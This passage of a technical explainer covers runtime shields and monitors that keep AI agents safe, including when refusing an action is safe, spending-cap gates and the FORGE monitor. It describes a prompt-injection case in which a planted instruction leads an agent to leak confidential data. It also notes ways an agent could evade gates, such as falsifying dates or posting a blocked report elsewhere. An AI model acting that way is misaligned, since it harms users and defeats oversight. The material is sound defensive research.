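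| Data | Combinations tested | Dependence found | Estimated η | 95% limit for shuffled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 160 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| File system, all facts | 15 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| File system, without the confirmation fact | 7 | 4 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

In the last row, the fact that records whether the agent has obtained confirmation was deliberately removed. The shield then treats transcripts with and without confirmation as the same state. The previous state helps to tell them apart, so the test found dependence on it in four of the seven combinations.

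Baheri and Wei warn that the test can refute a list of facts but never certify one, because it covers only situations that occur in the logs and misses any dependence that does not show up in the previous state. Looking further back requires more data. When they also included the previous action, the estimate for the reduced list rose from 0.18 to 0.63, but the test found dependence in only two of the seven combinations. On the grid, no combination had enough data left to test.

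The test is also too coarse to establish an η as small as the file-system certificate would need. Shuffled data can produce an estimate as high as 0.20 by chance, twenty times the value that could use up the risk budget. The clean result for the full list of facts therefore supports the certificate only weakly.

When a test fails, the engineer at least knows to add a fact, much as a spurious attack leads to a new predicate in abstraction refinement. But the engineer has then used the data to choose the facts, and the proof does not cover that case. Baheri and Wei recommend using one set of logs to develop the list and another to compute the certificate.

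### Verifying the agent itself

In all these cases, the missing information was about the agent's surroundings or its visible actions. To prove that the agent is safe without a shield, however, engineers have to determine what it will do, and that depends on what it has stored in its internal memory.

A recurrent neural network carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. In the 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that such a network can simulate any Turing machine if its weights are rational numbers and its hidden values have unlimited precision. So no program can decide, for every such network, whether it will ever take a given action. Real networks have limited precision and therefore finitely many hidden states, but a hidden state of 256 32-bit numbers can take 2⁸¹⁹² values.

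Current verifiers avoid most of this difficulty by limiting the number of steps they check. According to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026), most methods examine how small changes to the inputs affect a recurrent network over a fixed number of steps, without accounting for the different hidden states that earlier interactions could have produced. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) analyses agents together with their environment. One of its techniques computes a range for each hidden value, uses those ranges to compute the next step's, and repeats this for each step. If no action possible within the ranges is unsafe, the agent is safe for that many steps. The proof can fail for a safe agent because the ranges may include combinations of values that never occur.

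Another approach turns the network into a finite automaton. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the computation this requires grows exponentially with the number of hidden values, which restricts the approach to small networks. It adds that computing all the states an agent can reach becomes intractable for long runs.

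Engineers can also combine verification with a shield. Corsi, Amir and colleagues did this in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) to reduce the time a shield spends checking every action. They trained more than 250 agents on each of two navigation tasks and selected the five best for each. On the first task, none of the five collided in 100 random trials, but a verifier found that each would act unsafely on some inputs. A shield prevented all collisions in the tests. It changed only 5% to 11% of the actions but increased computing time by a factor of 31 to 40.

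Corsi and colleagues' method divides the possible inputs into regions. It first uses random samples to find regions where the agent appears safe, and a verifier then tries to prove that the agent is safe in each one. The shield runs only in the remaining regions. On the first task, it was active for 29% to 45% of the steps, and the factor fell to 13–22. Verification took 1.5 to 2.5 hours per agent. On the second task, the factor fell from 4.4–4.8 to 1.5–3.6, but they skipped the formal proof and relied on the samples, so the guarantee is only probabilistic.

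These agents react only to their current input, so a region of inputs is enough to predict their actions. For an agent with memory, each region would also have to specify what the agent has stored. A proof also covers only one version of the network, so the engineers would have to repeat it after further training. Corsi and colleagues note that it is unclear how to verify large language models at all.

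## When refusing an action is always safe

A shield has to look ahead because an action can be harmless in itself but make a later violation unavoidable, like opening the water tank's valve at 94 litres. But many software agents work in settings where blocking an action does no harm. For example, an unsent email discloses nothing. If refusing is harmless in every state, the shield doesn't need to solve a game, even if actions carry unbounded data and the record the rule depends on grows forever.

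### Why the computation stops in its first round

Write ⊥ for the reply "refuse the proposed action and do nothing". Suppose that refusing never lets a violation happen, so that for every state g outside the unsafe set U and every label l,

δ(g, l, ⊥) ∉ U.

The attractor computation starts with A₀ = U and adds Pre(U), the states where the environment has a move after which every reply leads into U. No state outside U qualifies, because ⊥ is a reply that stays outside. Therefore

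A₁ = U ∪ Pre(U) = U = A₀,

and the computation stops. The winning region is W = G \ U, the set of all states without a violation so far. The argument doesn't count states, labels or actions, so there may be infinitely many of each.

The shield permits the actions { a ∈ A : δ(g, l, a) ∉ U }, so it only has to check whether the proposed action would itself complete a violation. It is the most permissive shield because it uses the whole winning region.

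Refusing an action must be safe in every state that isn't already a violation. Even a few exceptions make it necessary to solve the safety game, and that computation may never finish. A robot at its base can always safely refuse to leave, but a robot away from its base with one unit of charge and a closed road ahead has no safe refusal.

The small bank from the discussion of refinement fails the condition too. It can refuse any loan, but its customers can withdraw money without its consent. If it has one euro in cash and owes two, a customer can withdraw one, leaving the bank with no cash and a debt of one euro. Refusing a loan in that round doesn't prevent this, so the bank must stop lending long before its cash runs out. A payment system that can turn down any payment only has to compare the amount with its balance, even though it also keeps track of unbounded sums of money.

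### A spending cap with numbers

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) studies rules of this kind for agents that call tools. Their actions carry unbounded data, such as the recipient and amount of a transfer. A gate checks each action before it takes effect and allows, blocks or replaces it.

One of Ray's examples is an assistant that may not transfer more than a fixed sum c to any one recipient in a day. For each pair of recipient and day, the gate keeps a running total s that starts at zero. It blocks a transfer of v if s + v > c. Suppose the cap is 1,000 euros and the agent proposes these transfers on a Monday:

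| Proposed transfer | Recipient's total before | Decision | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 to Ana | 0 | Allow | 400 |
| 350 to Ana | 400 | Allow | 750 |
| 300 to Ana | 750 | Block, since 1,050 exceeds the cap | 750 |
| 900 to Ben | 0 | Allow | 900 |
| 250 to Ana | 750 | Allow, since 1,000 is exactly the cap | 1,000 |

On Tuesday both recipients' totals start again from zero, because the gate keeps a separate total for each pair of recipient and date. A trusted clock has to supply the date. Otherwise the agent could get around the cap by putting a different date on a transfer.

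A blocked transfer leaves every total unchanged, so refusing is always safe. W therefore contains every state in which no total exceeds 1,000 euros. There are infinitely many such states, since any number of people may have received money, but the gate needs only one addition and one comparison per transfer. The agent can't get around the limit for one recipient by splitting a large payment to Ana into a hundred small ones, but it could still send 1,000 euros to each of fifty recipients, because the policy sets no overall limit.

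### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Security researchers developed the theory of such checks long before language-model agents existed. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analysed monitors that watch a program's steps and terminate the program when it is about to break a rule. Schneider showed that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, the equivalent of a shield's safety specifications, because it has no information about what the program will do later. The automata that describe these rules may have infinitely many states. For example, a rule that a variable must always equal the sum of all its earlier values requires a record that grows without bound. Schneider expected the policies that matter in practice to need only modest storage.

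*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) judges monitors by two requirements. A monitor is sound if everything it lets through obeys the policy, and transparent if it preserves the meaning of behaviour that already obeys the policy. The paper shows that monitors that can also hold back actions and insert new ones can enforce some policies that are not safety properties.

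Ray compares a gate with a monitor that can delay actions, using the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. The monitor holds the payment until the confirmation arrives, then releases both. Ray's gate must allow or block the payment at once and can't reverse that decision. If it blocks the payment, it may interfere with an agent that would have confirmed, and if it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come.

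Theorem 1 in Ray's paper covers gates that run as register automata, which are finite automata that can also store data values and keep counters. Such a gate can enforce a nonempty policy soundly and transparently if and only if the policy is a safety property and an automaton of this kind can recognise the acceptable histories, those that do not yet contain a violation. Remark 1 extends this to gates that run any program. The policy must still be a safety property, and a program must be able to decide whether a given finite history is acceptable.

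One direction of the proof repeats the one-round argument, in which the gate tracks the history and blocks any action that would make it unacceptable. For the other direction, suppose some infinite sequence of actions breaks the rule, but each of its finite beginnings could still be extended to a sequence that follows it. A transparent gate has to allow every one of these beginnings, because the agent might still go on to comply. The gate therefore allows the whole sequence, so it isn't sound.

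The word "nonempty" excludes the policy under which everything is a violation, even doing nothing. Ligatti and colleagues had found that this is the only computable safety property that no monitor can enforce. Ray's theorem also assumes that the gate receives true answers to any factual questions in the policy, such as whether an email contains personal data.

### Easy to run, sometimes impossible to analyse

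Someone writing a policy may want to check in advance whether it can be violated, because a typo can create a condition that never holds, and the gate will then run without error and block nothing. Ray's Theorem 6 proves that no program can perform this check for every policy with two counters that the policy can raise, lower and test for zero.

The proof again encodes a two-counter machine. Each time the agent performs the action "tick", the policy's automaton carries out one instruction of the machine. The only violation is reaching the halting instruction. A second action, "safe", leads to a state from which no violation is possible. The policy can therefore be violated exactly if the machine halts.

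A gate for this policy is nevertheless simple. At each tick it reads the current instruction and the two counters, computes the next instruction, and blocks the tick if that instruction is the halting one. It does not have to determine whether the machine would ever halt. The earlier safety game built from such a machine was undecidable because the system player had only one action and had to let the machine run. If the system player can refuse a tick, it wins from the start, whether or not the machine halts.

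*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) describes the same difference for ordinary programs. Deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever overwrite a disk's boot sector is as hard as the halting problem. A monitor avoids the question by waiting until the program is about to write there.

A more restricted class of policies can also be analyzed. Theorem 7 covers policies whose counters only grow and are compared only with fixed numbers, including policies that keep a separate set of counters for each recipient or other key. The spending cap is one such policy. The theorem shows that deciding whether a policy in this class can be violated is in PSPACE, which means a program can do it using memory that grows at most polynomially with the length of the policy, though it may take exponential time.

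Two simplifications make the search finite. Since totals never fall, the analysis can treat all totals above the cap as one value, which leaves 1,002 values for a cap of 1,000 euros. It also needs to track only one recipient, because if a sequence of transfers breaks the cap for Ana, the transfers to Ana break it on their own.

This can fail when counters are compared with each other. The difference between two growing counters can fall as well as rise, so comparing them can be as powerful as having counters that go down. For example, the rule that a payment system must never pay out more than it has taken in compares two growing totals and lies outside the class of Theorem 7, although enforcing it takes only one comparison per payment.

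### Policies that always return a verdict

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor of this kind called FORGE. Its policies are rules in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from given ones. FORGE records every message, tool call and tool result in a graph that links each event to the later events it may have influenced.

In the main example, an agent summarizes an outside company's document, which contains a planted instruction to send out internal data. The agent reads the document, then a confidential file, and then tries to email an external address. One set of rules marks everything that depends on untrusted input, and another marks everything that depends on confidential data. The policy forbids external emails that carry both marks. The marks can pass through any number of intermediate events, so the decision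 to allow an email may depend on the entire history.

This history has no maximum length, but it is finite whenever the agent proposes an action. Datalog evaluation ends with a unique result on every finite set of facts, and for a fixed policy its running time grows polynomially with the number of facts. FORGE can therefore always reach a verdict, unless a rule calls outside code, such as a text classifier, that doesn't return an answer. Checking a policy before deployment, for example for contradictory rules, is harder, and Palumbo and colleagues note that such checks are not always complete for recursive rules.

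In five trials of an attack like the one in the example, an agent with only a written instruction not to leak data sent out the secret every time, but never did so with FORGE. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on tool-using agents, adding the monitor to a prompting defence reduced the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%. But it also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack, from 83.7% to 62.5%.

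This loss shows that a safe refusal can still prevent useful work. FORGE treats each output of the language model as dependent on every message the model received. An agent that has read an untrusted document and a confidential file may therefore be unable to send any external email for the rest of the conversation, even a harmless one. In simulated airline customer service, however, FORGE raised the success rate from 74.7% to 81.5%. It returns a reason with each refusal, which the agent can use to correct its next attempt.

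### When doing nothing does harm

In Ray's model, refusal is safe by assumption. A blocked action has none of the effects that the policy covers, and Theorem 1 does not account for delays, retries or anything the agent learns from being refused. Ray handles those consequences in a separate model with finitely many states.

Changes in the agent's behaviour don't weaken the guarantee, because it holds for every sequence of proposals. But they can cause problems that the policy doesn't cover. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) warn in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that restrictions can lead agents to act in ways nobody anticipated. An agent that can't email a report might post it on a website, and the gate will stop this only if it controls that channel and the policy covers such posts.

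Delay is a more serious problem. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), distinguish actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the ticks of a clock. They compare two rules:

- After a failed login, nobody may log in for at least three time units.
- The system must deliver within three time units of every request.

Both are safety properties. A monitor can enforce the login rule by blocking logins until enough time has passed, but it can't enforce the delivery rule. If nothing has been delivered three ticks after a request, the rule is not yet broken, but the fourth tick breaks it and no monitor can stop the clock. Schneider had made the same point about a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it by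 stopping the program.

Basin and colleagues give exact conditions for enforcement in this setting. The most important is that every violation must trace back to an action the monitor could have prevented. This matches the one-round argument's condition that no environment move may complete a violation if the system player does nothing. Deciding whether a policy meets the conditions is PSPACE-complete for policies given as finite automata and undecidable for policies given as automata with a stack.

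Their monitors also have to allow all compliant behaviour, whereas a shield doesn't have to. The bank can't prevent withdrawals, so a monitor fails if it stops only the loan that would use up the last euro. A shield can enforce the stricter rule that cash must never fall below debt. Under this rule, refusing to lend is always safe, because only loans change the difference between cash and debt. Solving a safety game amounts to finding such a rule, but for the bank, the plain computation never finishes.

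A stricter rule for refusing actions can't keep a system safe if the system keeps moving after a refusal. A car at full speed keeps going after its shield rejects a steering command, and an open valve keeps filling a tank while the agent waits. The shield needs a safe action to replace the rejected one, such as braking, and a way to determine how early to start it.

### Half-finished work

Software can also get into states where stopping does damage. Schneider gives the example of a shop that, once a customer has paid, must do nothing except provide the service. A monitor can block every other action, but it can't make the shop deliver. If the shop stops, it hasn't broken the rule, but the customer has lost the money. The stronger rule, that service must follow payment, is not a safety property. Adding a deadline makes it one, but then the rule can be broken by time passing, which the monitor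 can't block.

In an example by Basin and colleagues, a system must respond to a failure by undoing its recent steps in reverse order before it does anything else. A second failure before it finishes breaks this rule, so a monitor can enforce the rule only if it can prevent failures rather than just observe them. Hamlen and colleagues similarly note that a monitor may have to reverse a partly completed computation when it finds a violation, whereas an analysis done in advance finds the problem before the computation starts.

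A refusal can come too late. Suppose a program declares that it no longer needs a resource, and a service gives the resource to another program. If the first program then uses it again, the service cannot take it back from either. The monitor would have to refuse the declaration, but doing so correctly requires determining whether the program will ever use the resource again, which is undecidable in general.

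A similar gap arises when an action takes effect later than the agent proposes it. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that a message can stay queued after its approval has ended. Suppose a policy forbids the assistant to send anything after the user has withdrawn access. At nine o'clock the assistant schedules an email for noon, and at ten the user withdraws access. If the gate checked only the scheduling, the email will go out at noon in violation of the policy, without any further action by the agent. The gate has to control the sending itself or refuse all requests to schedule emails.

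Whether refusing a retry is safe depends on which outcome the designer counts as a violation. If an agent receives no confirmation that a payment went through, refusing a second attempt prevents a double payment but may leave the bill unpaid.

### Sorting agent tasks

By this test, much of what office agents do requires no safety game. Kaptein and colleagues describe one agent that looks up support tickets and answers them, and another that collects financial data and emails an analysis. In both cases, refusing to read a record or send a message leaves the world unchanged. The file-system agent that Baheri and Wei tested could also stop at any time, and stopping is safe in their model.

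The table sorts some typical tasks. For a mixed task, the answer can change partway through.

| Task | Is refusing safe? | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Reading records, sending emails or reports | Usually | A warning or legal notice with a deadline |
| Transfers and refunds under a cap | Usually | A bill that is due |
| Deleting files or pushing code | Before the first step | A change that is half complete |
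| Scheduled messages and orders | Only if the gate can still cancel them | Withdrawn approval |
| Replacing one booking with another | Before the old booking is gone | No new booking available |
| Keeping an online service running | Often not | Quiet periods with spare capacity |
| Driving, flying or filling a tank | No | Parked or switched off |

For the tasks near the top, designers can avoid most of the exceptions by checking a whole transaction before its first step, or by making its steps take effect together. For example, an agent that moves money between two accounts should not withdraw it until the gate has checked the deposit.

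Refusing an action can be unsafe when an agent is rebooking a flight. If the agent cancels the old flight and the gate then refuses the new one as too expensive, the customer has no flight. Requiring the agent to book the new flight first prevents this without planning. But if the airline doesn't allow overlapping bookings, the agent has to cancel first, and another customer may take the last seat before the agent can book it. A shield that guarantees the customer a flight must then consider this possibility before allowing the cancellation, and refuse the cancellation unless the airline can hold the seat.
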